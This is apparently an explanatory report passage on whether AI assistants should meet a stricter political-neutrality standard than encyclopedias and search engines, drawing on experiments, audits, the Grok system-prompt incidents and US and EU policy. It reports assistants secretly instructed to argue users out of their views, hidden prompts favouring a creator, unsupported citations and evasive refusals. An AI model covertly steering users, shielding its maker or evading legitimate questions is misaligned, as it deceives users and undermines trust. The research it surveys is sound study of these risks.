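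The article and the chatbot reduced belief in the rumours by similar amounts, and the effect was still visible after the election. In Hackenburg's study, by contrast, conversation had a clear advantage over the written message, but it also contained more material. In the rumour experiment, the chatbot appeared to raise people's trust in elections more than the article did, at least before the result was known. But only a tenth of the participants were in the article group, so the experiment could easily have missed or exaggerated a small difference between the formats.

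These results suggest that, in the photo ID debate, an accurate article about how rare in-person fraud is would correct a mistaken voter about as well as a chat with the same information. Conversation might have more effect on broader attitudes, such as whether elections feel secure, but the evidence for that is limited.

The researchers in these comparisons did not deliberately slant their tools toward one side of a policy debate. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) did vary the slant. Participants used an AI search tool to learn about ranked-choice voting, and biased information strongly affected their opinion of it. A flattering tone had a smaller, separate effect. But all the participants used the same kind of tool. No experiment has yet presented the same slanted material on a political question to some people as a chat, to others as ranked links and to others as an article, so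 it is not known whether slant does more harm in an assistant than in a search engine.

### Whether the conversation happens at all

An assistant can only persuade people who talk to it about politics. In the main part of their field experiment, Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 Americans an assistant for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some people's assistants began arguing against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. This is about half a point on a five-point scale, or 21 percentage points in the share of people who support the policy.

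The hidden campaign failed partly because the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even among people who saw the arguments because of the hidden instruction, the estimated effect was only 0.068, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the slanted assistant as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

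These results suggest that secret campaigning in unrelated chats is a poor strategy, at least when a company relies on instructions as restrained as these. They are weaker evidence about a voter who asks about photo ID directly, because that voter wants a full answer. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 3 to 4 percent of the conversations in two large collections were political, and that in 89.5 percent of the political messages users were looking for information, writing something or working on a document.

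A small share of conversations can still involve many voters. Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election and estimated that up to 13 percent of eligible voters had used a chatbot to find information relevant to their choice. More respondents named internet search (29 percent) than chatbots (9 percent) as a source of political information over the previous four weeks. Assistants have gained many users since then, so a slanted answer could now reach a much larger part of the electorate than in 2024, even if it persuades no better than slanted search results.

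## What outsiders can check in each kind of tool

Slant does less damage when other people can find it and point it out. If someone cuts the supporters' case from a Wikipedia article on voter ID, any reader can see who did it and restore the passage. But probably only one person will ever read a chat answer that omits that case, and they may not know anything is missing. Inspectability is how far users and outsiders can see the sources, choices and alternatives behind an output. It can make slant much easier to prove in one tool than in another that is equally slanted.

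### One question, four tools

Suppose someone looks up whether voter ID laws reduce turnout and suspects that the tool has favoured one side. What they can check depends on where they looked:

| What to look for | Wikipedia article | Library catalogue | Results page | Chat answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sources | Footnotes, often for each sentence | Author, publisher and date of each item | Name and address of each linked site | Links in some answers, but none for what the model learned in training |
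| Visible alternatives | Other views in the article; rejected wording in old versions | Other titles under the same subject heading | The other links, here and on later pages | Usually only those the assistant chose to mention, unless the user asks for more |
| Stable public copy | Yes, and every old version has its own address | Public, but shows only current holdings | No; the order changes with time and place | No; only the user has it, unless they share it |
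| Record of changes | Every edit, with its date and the editor's username or other label | Rarely public | Notices of major updates, but no log of rankings | Release notes and some published instructions |
| Named person responsible | Nobody; many editors use pseudonyms | Usually a library director or board | A company, but no individual | A company, but no individual |
| Correction route | Edit the article or argue on its talk page | Ask the library to buy or reconsider a book | Send feedback to the company | Send feedback; correcting the assistant usually affects only that chat |

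Wikipedia does best on most of these points, but no named person is responsible for an article. Its footnotes can also cite sources that don't support the text, and editors have a tag for marking these. A library catalogue shows what the library owns but very little about why. In Llano County, it took a lawsuit to get a judge's finding on why the library had removed 17 books. A search results page shows which sites rank highest but doesn't explain the ranking.

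### Why a chat answer is hard to check

Someone who complains about a chat answer may find that nobody else can reproduce it. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) put 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, repeating each one 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States. When the same product answered the same question twice, the first item listed differed 32 percent of the time. The questions called for lists, such as products or warning signs, rather than political arguments. But subjective questions got less stable answers than objective ones, so an assistant's arguments about photo ID may well vary more than its list of accepted documents. The researchers didn't log in, so personalisation could add further differences between users.

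Knowing the sources explains this variation in some products but not in others. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* is a 2026 audit of Reddit Answers, which summarizes posts from the discussion site Reddit. It found that nearly all the variation between runs came from which posts the tool retrieved. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that answers citing more of the same sites were only slightly more alike. The difference may be because general assistants draw on the whole web and on their training. Requiring them to list their sources would still leave much of the variation unexplained.

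Most chats are also private. Google Trends shows anyone which searches are becoming popular, but Çetin and colleagues note that chatbots have no comparable public data. An outsider therefore can't easily tell how many people asked about photo ID last month or how they worded the question.

Researchers can get around this by asking users to donate their conversations. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations from 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, along with logs of the pages each assistant retrieved. When ChatGPT searched the web, it retrieved about 43 pages per prompt on average but cited only about four.

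Amani and colleagues then split answers into single claims and used models to check each claim against the retrieved pages. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14 and 53 percent of claims were supported only by pages the assistant had retrieved but not cited. At least another 15 to 20 percent were not supported by any retrieved page, and these claims scored lowest for accuracy. A match between a claim and a page doesn't prove that the claim came from that page, since the model may have learned it in training. But a user who opened all four links still couldn't trace a good part of the answer.

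Omissions are even harder to spot. If the 39 uncited pages included the best research on the other side, a reader couldn't tell from the answer. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured one-sidedness with 168 debate questions, counting an answer as one-sided unless it included at least one statement for each side. Even by this lenient standard, tools that write long research reports gave one-sided answers to between 55 percent of the questions (OpenAI's GPT-5) and 95 percent (Microsoft's Copilot). The questions were leading, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, so a one-sided answer was partly what the user had asked for. The products have also changed since August 2025.

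### Do the citations support the answers?

Links are the main thing a user can check, so it matters whether the linked pages support the text. In early 2023 the Stanford researchers Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited Bing Chat, Neeva, Perplexity and YouChat by hand. According to Axios' *Chat-based search flunks the "show your work" test*, about half the answers contained unsupported statements or inaccurate citations, and one citation in four did not support its sentence. The answers that seemed most helpful were often the worst supported.

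Later results vary widely, even within one company. In the *DeepTRACE* tests, 79 percent of the citations in GPT-5's long research reports supported the statement they were attached to, compared with 31 percent when the same model did an ordinary web search.

Two studies of Google's AI Overviews seem to contradict each other on how often the cited pages support the overviews' claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, checked 98,020 claims from overviews on trending searches and found that the cited pages supported all but 11 percent. About 4 percent conflicted with a cited page, and the pages did not cover the other 7 percent. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined overviews on medical questions and estimated that only 57 percent of the cited statements it could check had adequate support, with a margin of error from 45 to 69 percent. About a fifth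 of all the statements were factual but had no citation.

The two studies cover different subjects and use different tests. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited anywhere in the overview supported it, even loosely. The medical study compared each statement with the text cited for that statement. The 11 percent figure is more useful for judging whether Google's summaries stray from their sources, and the 57 percent figure is more useful to someone who clicks on one link to check one sentence.

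An answer could correctly state that most studies find that voter ID laws have little or no effect on turnout, but link to the 2017 paper that found a large effect. The link would work and the paper would be relevant, but its finding would contradict the sentence. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a study by van Dort and Heuss that offers a reason for such mismatches. In the model they examined, whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage.

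How often an assistant cites sources is also a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on questions about the news. GPT-5 cited sources in 98 percent of its answers and was accurate in 85 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 85 percent, and was accurate in 94 percent. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern, but a standard that only counted citations would have ranked GPT-5 above the more accurate Gemini 3 Pro.

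### Which sites the links lead to

A citation can be accurate and still lead to a site that few readers could evaluate. Before the November 2026 midterms, the Washington Post asked chatbots about the elections and found that ChatGPT cited a site called the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers, and Copilot in 75 percent. Ben Torres Ezrick built the site using AI agents to compile dossiers on thousands of candidates, and hoped chatbots would use it (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*). It was one of three tiny sites, all almost entirely dependent on AI, that chatbots frequently relied on for voting information.

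The Ballot Brief was open about what it was, unlike the sites Huo (2026) covered for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*. Those sites, whose origin is unknown, posed as local newspapers in important House races. ChatGPT used them in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A voter who checked the link would have seen what looked like a local paper's name, so showing the source helps only if the reader can find out who is behind it.

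Language models wrote some of the sources that generative search engines cite. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) audited these engines' citations for AI-written pages. Of the 19,154 pages the audit could retrieve and classify, a detector labelled about 16 percent as AI-generated, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026). The figure is approximate because such detectors make mistakes. More than a quarter of the cited addresses couldn't be tested because the page was gone, wouldn't load or contained no text.

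Google's AI Overviews cite more credible sites, on average, than those on the first page of search results. Xu and colleagues scored news and other sites for credibility from 0 to 1, and the sites cited in the Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the first page. But about 30 percent of the cited sites didn't appear on that page, so a user can't treat those results as a full list of what the summary drew on. Claims based on more credible sources also weren't reliably more faithful to those sources.

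### How Grok's hidden instructions came to light

Even a perfect list of sources wouldn't reveal an instruction to favour some of them. In February 2025, users of xAI's assistant Grok got it to display its system prompt, which included an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

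On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects, including baseball. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It also promised to stop employees from changing the prompts without review and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

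Publication let outsiders read a new instruction, added in early July, for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Days later Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction. But when the company apologised on 12 July, it mainly blamed other instructions that outdated code had fed to the bot for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct. Outsiders could not check that part of the explanation.

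People noticed the May change because it misfired, affecting even answers to questions about baseball. An instruction to be a little more sceptical of research on voters without ID would have produced ordinary-looking answers, so users would have been unlikely to notice it.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. For OpenAI's models, Amani and colleagues had to use prompts that other people had reverse-engineered. When they gave one OpenAI model another's instructions about when to search the web, it searched on 478 of 1,000 questions, down from 634. The other model searched on only 140 of the same questions. The prompt clearly affected behaviour, but most of the difference came from the models themselves, and publishing a prompt reveals nothing about that part.

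A published prompt may not explain sudden changes in a chatbot's answers either. For *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had five chatbot configurations score 40 presidential actions twice a day for a month. On five days in September, Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. At its highest effort setting, it gave 14 percent of the actions a score of zero (no material long-run effect) on those days, compared with at most 2.5 percent on average at other times. Anthropic listed only one version of the prompt, dated 24 July, and Vasilyev couldn't determine the cause. The same month, Mistral's chatbot became less confident and gave milder scores after an update that users could see mainly as a renamed option.

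### What testers can do with an assistant

Vasilyev could detect these changes only because anyone can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly. Nobody can ask a *Britannica* editor to write the article on voter ID 600 times, or to write it again after a tester swaps the parties' names. Wikipedia's talk pages record only the reasons editors share with each other. An assistant is the hardest of the four tools to check from a single answer, but a researcher with time and money may find it easier to test than a human editor.

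Repeating a question can show that a pattern is more than one odd reply. In Vasilyev's experiment, when two configurations scored the same action on the same day, they disagreed about whether it had done good or harm only about 4 percent of the time. All five configurations ranked the last four administrations in the same order, with Obama's highest and Trump's second administration lowest. This doesn't establish slant, because there is no agreed answer to compare the scores with, and Claude had helped to choose the actions. But critics can now examine 12,000 published scores instead of relying on a screenshot.

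How many repetitions a tester needs depends on how close the alternatives are. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that when one item had a clear lead, eight runs were almost always enough to identify it as the one a product most often put first. When two items were close, eight runs identified the right one only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60 percent of the time. If an assistant opened some answers on photo ID with fraud and others with access to voting, a few tries could mislead a tester about which it put first more often.

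Testers can also watch part of an assistant's research. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the midterms and recorded what the models searched for, found and cited. Claude looked for polls in 30 percent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 percent, while GPT and Gemini focused on positions. Most pairs of models shared less than a tenth of their sources. Encyclopedia editors make similar choices about what to look up, but they usually don't leave a record of their searches.

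Ordinary users have a simpler way to check an AI assistant. Someone who gets an answer critical of photo ID can ask for the strongest case in favour and compare the two. They have to think of asking, and the assistant may give a weak version of the argument, but they can't make the same request of an article or a list of links.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude also contain public promises that outsiders can test the products against. Google publishes its handbook for quality raters but keeps its ranking formula secret. Researchers can still test its search engine by sending it thousands of queries, as they can with an assistant. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 queries and found that AI Overviews appeared for 7.5 percent of political searches and 46 percent of searches about hobbies, although Google doesn't disclose its rules for when they appear. Being easy to test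 repeatedly therefore gives assistants a much larger advantage over human editors than over search engines.

Assistants can also do better in tests than their critics expect. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested how chatbots and search engines handled foreign propaganda. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) reports that the chatbots failed less often, even though the test was lenient to search engines, which failed only when all the relevant links on the first page gave false information. Chatbots and search engines linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media at mostly similar rates, so checking only their sources would not have revealed the difference.

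All this depends on testing the product that people use. Researchers often send their questions through an API, a connection that lets one program query another, because it is faster than typing into an app. In the conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, Grok cited 1.8 percent of the pages it retrieved. When the researchers sent questions to a Grok model through the API, it cited about 25 percent. The questions and model versions differed, which may explain part of the gap, but an API test could make a product seem good at showing its sources when its users rarely see any.

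## Whether these differences justify a stricter standard

A single answer from an assistant is hard to check, but in the few direct comparisons a chatbot changed people's opinions about as much as a search engine did. Some parts of the case for a stricter standard are therefore better supported than others. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Slant in an assistant can change what users think and write.
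2. Users see less of how an assistant reached its answer than they do with an encyclopedia article or a page of links.
3. Very many people rely on assistants from a few companies, so one company's slant reaches all of them.
4. People treat an assistant as a helper that works for them, and trust it accordingly.
5. The makers of a tool owe more care when it is influential, hard to check, widely shared and trusted.
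6. Developers should therefore hold assistants to a higher standard of neutrality than search engines and reference works.

The political scientist Andrew Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that people treat AI "like an advisor, not a broadcaster", can't see the assumptions behind its answers, and increasingly let it act for them. Hall and two colleagues estimated from a survey that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics.

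### What each premise supports

Assistants' influence is a weak reason to tolerate less slant in their answers about photo ID than in an encyclopedia article, because nobody has shown that the same slant does more harm in a chat. Hall concedes that assistants' effects could be larger or smaller than those of other media. Influence is a better reason to make the standard cover more tasks. An assistant can finish a voter's sentences, which search engines and encyclopedias don't do, and the experiments on co-writing found that suggestions can change what people say in their own name.

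Assistants' answers are hard to check, and ordinary users won't run the repeated tests that researchers do, so it is reasonable to ask developers to publish such tests. The same argument applies to search engines, because their rankings are also hard to check.

People rely on a few companies for search as well as for AI assistants. Google has held roughly 90 percent of general search outside China for over a decade, according to Stucke's *AI, Antitrust, and the Marketplace of Ideas* (2025). This concentration may be a reason to have a neutrality standard for both, but it can't explain why the standard for assistants should be stricter.

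Even if all these facts favoured a stricter standard, the principle linking them to a duty is questionable. A campaigning newspaper may be influential and widely trusted, yet most people don't think it owes its readers balance, because they know it is campaigning. The principle is more convincing if it applies only when people can't tell that somebody is trying to influence them, but a developer could then satisfy it by being open about an assistant's leanings.

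### Judging the same sentence alike

"In-person voter fraud is rare" is equally true in an encyclopedia, on a search results page and in a chat with an AI assistant. If an encyclopedia editor may print the sentence, it would be arbitrary to penalise a developer whose assistant produces it.

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), of the think tank TechFreedom, make a similar objection to a proposal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to police ideological steering in AI. They point out that the *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 promised impartiality without "prejudice or bias of any kind", which is more than AI companies promise, and that the FTC has never policed an encyclopedia's objectivity. In 2004 the FTC's chairman declined to act on a complaint about Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", because he would have had to evaluate the news itself. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight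 for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) say they think everyone would be outraged if an agency told newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer because they had put ideology ahead of accuracy.

Even if identical sentences should be treated alike, different products may need different rules. In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Brown (2026) agrees that social media platforms should apply the same policies to harmful content whether a person or an AI made it, but adds that new technology can create problems the old policies never had to cover. For example, most people could once accuse a politician only in words, but now they can fabricate a convincing video.

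Unlike search engines and reference works, assistants can word an answer differently for each user. If an assistant tells Democrats but not Republicans about the weaknesses of voter registration, the pattern may be unfair even if every sentence is acceptable. The need to treat sources consistently is therefore an argument against judging an assistant's individual sentences more strictly for slant, but not against requiring evidence about how its answers differ between users.

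*Between Search and Platform* (2026) applies consistency to tasks, arguing that when ChatGPT looks things up online, the job is "substantively identical" to a search engine's. That is true of finding the pages, but summarising the research on turnout is closer to an encyclopedia editor's job. If like tasks deserve like rules, an assistant's summary should meet a standard close to Wikipedia's. This would be stricter than the standard for search engines but no stricter than the one for reference works.

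### Whether competing assistants can supply the balance

A newspaper can take sides partly because readers can buy a different one, and the same might be true of assistants. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity". Each assistant may be biased, but users can compare several or pick the one that suits them.

Their formal definition requires only that the variance of the answers across systems, a measure of how far apart they are, exceed some threshold. Ten assistants that ranged from mildly to fiercely opposed to photo ID could meet it. A balanced market would need assistants on both sides, and people would have to use them.

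In 2025, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had Americans rate the slant of AI models' answers to disputed political questions. On average, people saw a left-wing slant in every major model except Google's Gemini, and most of all in Grok. Stray and colleagues later tested five models and found that all except Grok gave default answers that won clearly more approval from liberals. The studies used different questions and model versions, so Grok may have changed. But the earlier result suggests that a company whose owner rejects "woke" AI can still release an assistant that people see as left-leaning.

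Some companies sell openly partisan assistants. When Brookings gave political quizzes to Arya, an assistant from the conservative social network Gab, Arya gave conservative answers to nearly every question. It also changed its answer on 42.5 percent of the questions when the researchers repeated them. A supporter of photo ID could find an assistant that agreed with them, but it might not describe the research reliably.

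Stucke gives another reason to doubt that competition will bring variety. To answer questions about recent events, a model needs results from a good search engine. He argues that only Google can supply them at the necessary scale and quality, so rival developers must depend on it or fall behind. In Miyazaki and Thompson's audit of answers about Senate races, the models mostly used different sources, which is some evidence against his argument, though two assistants could draw different pages from the same index.

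Stray and colleagues worry that if this kind of pluralism succeeded, hostile groups would each trust different information sources. They would prefer a source that everyone trusts, because people who share no source find it harder to settle other disagreements. They argue that the public needs several widely used assistants that both sides trust, but they don't want every AI to be neutral and accept that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy.

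Pluralism also depends on disclosure, because users can't choose between leanings they don't know about. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down an assistant's biases on, for example, economic and social questions, and list possible sources such as the training data and the make-up of the development team. So even people who accept assistants that take sides have a reason to demand more proof from developers of what those leanings are.

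### What loyalty to the user requires

If an assistant works for its user, it should sometimes be one-sided. A campaigner who asks for a speech against photo ID would get poor help from a draft that gave half its length to the other side. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* counts writing such a speech as neutral and refusing to write it as a failure of neutrality. This makes sense as long as a campaigner for photo ID would get an equally good speech.

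Loyalty doesn't require an assistant to repeat falsehoods. If the campaigner for photo ID wanted to claim that thousands of impostors had voted in the last election, the assistant would, under the experts' rules, correct the claim "without overcorrecting". It could point out the lack of evidence and still write a forceful speech about public confidence in elections.

Loyalty is a stronger argument against hidden purposes. *Corporate Loyalty* reports that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators, and warns that a model that isn't neutral can work against the user's goals. A voter might get excellent answers about photo ID and then a slanted one about a bill to regulate AI companies. Search engines can have similar conflicts of interest, but someone who asks an assistant for advice has more reason to feel betrayed. This supports a stricter rule about developers' aims,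 whether the assistant answers a question or drafts a letter.

Loyalty is a poorer guide when users simply want an assistant to agree with them. Fisher and colleagues describe "reflective neutrality", in which the assistant mirrors each user's leaning, and note that it may reinforce people's biases. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Hall has the same doubt about choosing an assistant for its values, asking whether it is good if the assistant "only tells you things you already believe".

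People may want answers that agree with them less than developers fear. In Stray's study, answers written for a person's own side scored about 0.75 for approval on a scale from 0 to 1, and balanced answers scored just under 0.70. The drop in approval was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 percent among conservatives on abortion. Hall and colleagues also found that users thought answers were less biased and of higher quality when the researchers had told the model to be neutral. But someone who approves of a balanced answer in a survey might still prefer an assistant that agrees with them when choosing one to use every day.

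### Evasion and false balance

A developer that fears penalties for slant can make its assistant say less, just as American broadcast stations seem to have said less under the Fairness Doctrine. Brookings found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer political quiz questions far more often than its predecessor, and that Gemini refused consistently. But the questions were about the assistants' own preferences, and an assistant that won't reveal a preference on photo ID may still explain the debate well.

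Too much balance is also a risk. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions that they thought deserved a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints 68.8 percent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 percent, while GPT-4o mostly answered directly. Hall recalls that in February 2024 Gemini gave no answer when asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more. Google soon fixed that answer, and these models are now old. But the same fault could lead an assistant to treat the claim that impostors swing elections as one of two respectable views.

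A well-designed standard can count evasion as a failure. Under Stray's criterion, a refusal with no slant might still fail because it may get little approval from either side. The criterion also applies mainly to disputes over values, so it doesn't require balance on the factual question of how common fraud is.

Some users will complain of false balance whatever the standard. Stray's participants strongly disliked 4 percent of the balanced answers and 7 percent of the default ones, but they criticised the balanced answers more often for pretending that there were two sides. One wrote that there was "no place for school vouchers, period". The dispute over school vouchers is about values as well as evidence, so the complaint doesn't show that the answer was wrong. But if every complaint could lead to a fine, developers would have a strong incentive to avoid the subject. Stronger enforcement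 is therefore more likely than published tests to encourage evasion.

### Who would judge

Someone has to decide whether an answer is slanted, and a government may be a bad choice. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a draft policy under which AI companies could be deceiving consumers if they distort outputs for undisclosed ideological objectives. *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, says a company could comply by repeatedly and clearly disclosing that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what users ask for or expect. On paper, then, the FTC would require disclosure rather than balance, so a company could openly sell a partisan assistant.

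Officials would still have to decide which assistants needed a disclosure. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asks how the FTC would tell a political agenda from an ordinary mistake, or from a view the evidence supports. An official who believed voter fraud was common might mistake an accurate answer about it for ideological steering. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories note that the draft's examples of distortion include "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices", which are mostly concerns of the political left. They warn that a later commission could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines.

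Brown shows that the user's right to information can support arguments both for and against neutrality rules. A rule that restricts what a chatbot may tell people about abortion could violate that right. But if citizens have a right to be well informed, a government might have a duty to make chatbots present contrasting views. Brown also discusses an argument by the philosophers Chomanski and Lauwaert against compulsory labels for political content made with AI. In their view, the more a label reduces trust in a message, the more tempted a government will be to look for reasons to label messages it dislikes. Compulsory disclosures of bias could create the same temptation.

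Without a public arbiter, developers decide for themselves what counts as slant, and Hall objects to that too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have used their own models to grade their assistants for bias, and Hall's research found that such grades often differ from people's. He proposes that Americans from across the political spectrum rate the answers, and that outside organisations check how clearly companies explain their methods, without ruling on which answers are right. Such ratings would work for whether photo-ID laws are fair, but not for how often fraud occurs, because the raters could be mistaken about the facts.

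Whoever judges neutrality may be biased. This is a serious objection to a government fining developers for what their assistants say, but a much weaker one to a developer voluntarily adopting a stricter standard and letting outsiders test it.

### If neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues give several reasons why no assistant can be completely neutral, and each affects a different kind of neutrality. They argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are political positions too. This defeats a rule that an assistant should find the middle on photo ID, but not Stray's criterion that both sides should accept the answer as fair. Fisher and colleagues also point out that nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or predict all the consequences of an answer, which makes neutrality of aim and effect hard to verify. Neutrality of procedure is easier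 to verify, since a tester can check whether campaigners on both sides get equally good speeches.

They add that neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility. A standard can state this openly, as the BBC does when it declines to be impartial about democracy. A model's answers also vary at random, so it could be neutral on average and still give a slanted reply. A workable rule would therefore limit how often replies are slanted, rather than treat a single one as a breach.

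Most of these arguments apply equally to encyclopedias and broadcasters. Wikipedia's editors can't find a neutral midpoint either, and their sources are also biased. If the impossibility of perfect neutrality ruled out every neutrality standard, it would rule out theirs too, so it is no reason to treat assistants differently. It rules out only the demand for perfect neutrality. People can see that an answer that leaves out every reason for photo ID is more slanted than one that gives the main reasons on both sides, even if they disagree about what perfect neutrality would be.

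Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. Applied to the question of whether voters should have to show photo ID, they would work as follows:

| Approximation | What the user would get | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing |
| Avoidance | Related facts, such as the current ID rules | Stating the current rules can look like support for them |
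| Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and answers get long |
| Output transparency | A slanted answer with a label | People may be influenced despite the label |
| Uniform neutrality | Much the same answer as everyone else | The assistant can't adapt to the user's needs |
| Reflective neutrality | An answer that leans the user's way | It may reinforce the user's biases |
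| System transparency | A published account of the assistant's overall leanings | The slant remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Answers conflict, and users may not know the leanings |

Output transparency, reflective neutrality, system transparency and diversity all allow a slanted answer. An encyclopedia following the output transparency rule could print a partisan article on photo ID as long as it labeled it as partisan. A standard that accepted any of the eight approximations would be looser than Wikipedia's, so anyone who uses the list has to specify which ones are acceptable for which tasks.

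Treating both sides equally also faces the moral objection that it may help preserve the status quo when one side already has more power. Someone might say this about photo ID, since citizens without the right documents have less influence than the legislators who write the rules. Stray and colleagues reply that seeking equal approval gives a minority view more weight than its numbers would, that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away, and that people often dispute which side is weaker. These are good reasons for an assistant to start from equal treatment, though the smaller side in an opinion poll isn't always the one with less power.

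### Four positions on the standard

Szóka and colleagues, the Cato Institute, and Public Knowledge and its co-signatories all argue that the government should have no more power over an assistant's viewpoint than over a newspaper's. Their arguments are mostly about the limits of government, so a developer could agree with them and still set itself a demanding neutrality standard. *Between Search and Platform* supports equal treatment for a different reason, arguing that products that do the same job belong in the same legal category.

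Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, told Fox News that AI "should be a neutral tool for information". The FTC's draft singles out AI, but Cato notes that the agency made a very similar argument about Apple News, so its theory isn't unique to assistants. Hall and Brookings want assistants to undergo independent tests of political bias. Their proposals would raise the standard by requiring more proof of neutrality, but wouldn't necessarily require assistants to be less slanted than an encyclopedia may be.

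One alternative is a looser standard with more choice for users. Cato would rather teach people to evaluate AI answers than regulate those answers, and Fisher and colleagues include a diverse market among their ways to approximate neutrality. This approach suits people who want an assistant that shares their views, but it does little for someone who uses the assistant that came with their phone and never learns which way it leans.

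*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* sets a separate rule for each type of request. Hall wants assistants to state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming and to set out the main perspectives when the dispute is about values. Fisher and colleagues similarly want a direct answer to "Where can I vote?" and a range of views in response to questions of political opinion. Under this approach, an assistant handling requests about voter photo ID would list the accepted documents, state that in-person voter fraud is rare, present both sides of the debate over whether the requirement is fair, and write a one-sided speech on request.

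The arguments about loyalty, false balance and comparable tasks all support this last position, but it depends on the assistant classifying requests correctly. "Why do politicians want to stop people voting?" could be a sincere question about photo ID, a loaded premise that needs correcting, or the start of a campaign speech. Stray and colleagues found that answers to politically charged questions like this received less approval than answers to neutral ones. If the assistant mistook the question for a request for advocacy, someone who wanted information would get only one side's case.

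## What law and government policy require

Neither US federal law nor European Union law contains a general rule that AI assistants must be politically neutral. American policy comes closest to setting a higher standard for assistants than for other sources, but the part already in force covers only models the federal government buys. European rules cover many more products, including search engines, but they address risk and manipulation and don't require balance.

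| Instrument | Who has to comply | What it requires on slant | Search engines and reference works |
|---|---|---|---|
| US purchasing rules (2025) | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts | Truthful answers, and no deliberate partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or can easily see them | Only for a language model inside a product the agency buys |
| FTC's proposed statement (2026) | Companies that market AI systems | No undisclosed steering away from what users expect | Not covered as such, though the underlying ban on deception applies to most businesses |
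| EU Digital Services Act (2022) | Online intermediaries, with extra duties for the largest | Assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate | Google Search, Bing and Wikipedia have these duties |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | No seriously harmful manipulation | Only for their AI features |

### Two principles for models the government buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. In December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), with instructions to agencies for applying those principles.

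The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An agency's assistant should therefore state plainly that in-person voter fraud is rare, and say that studies disagree about whether ID laws reduce turnout.

The second is "ideological neutrality". Models must be nonpartisan tools, and developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The first exception allows a model to give a civil servant the best case against photo ID when asked. The second would apparently allow a vendor to supply a model with a political leaning if users could easily find out what it was.

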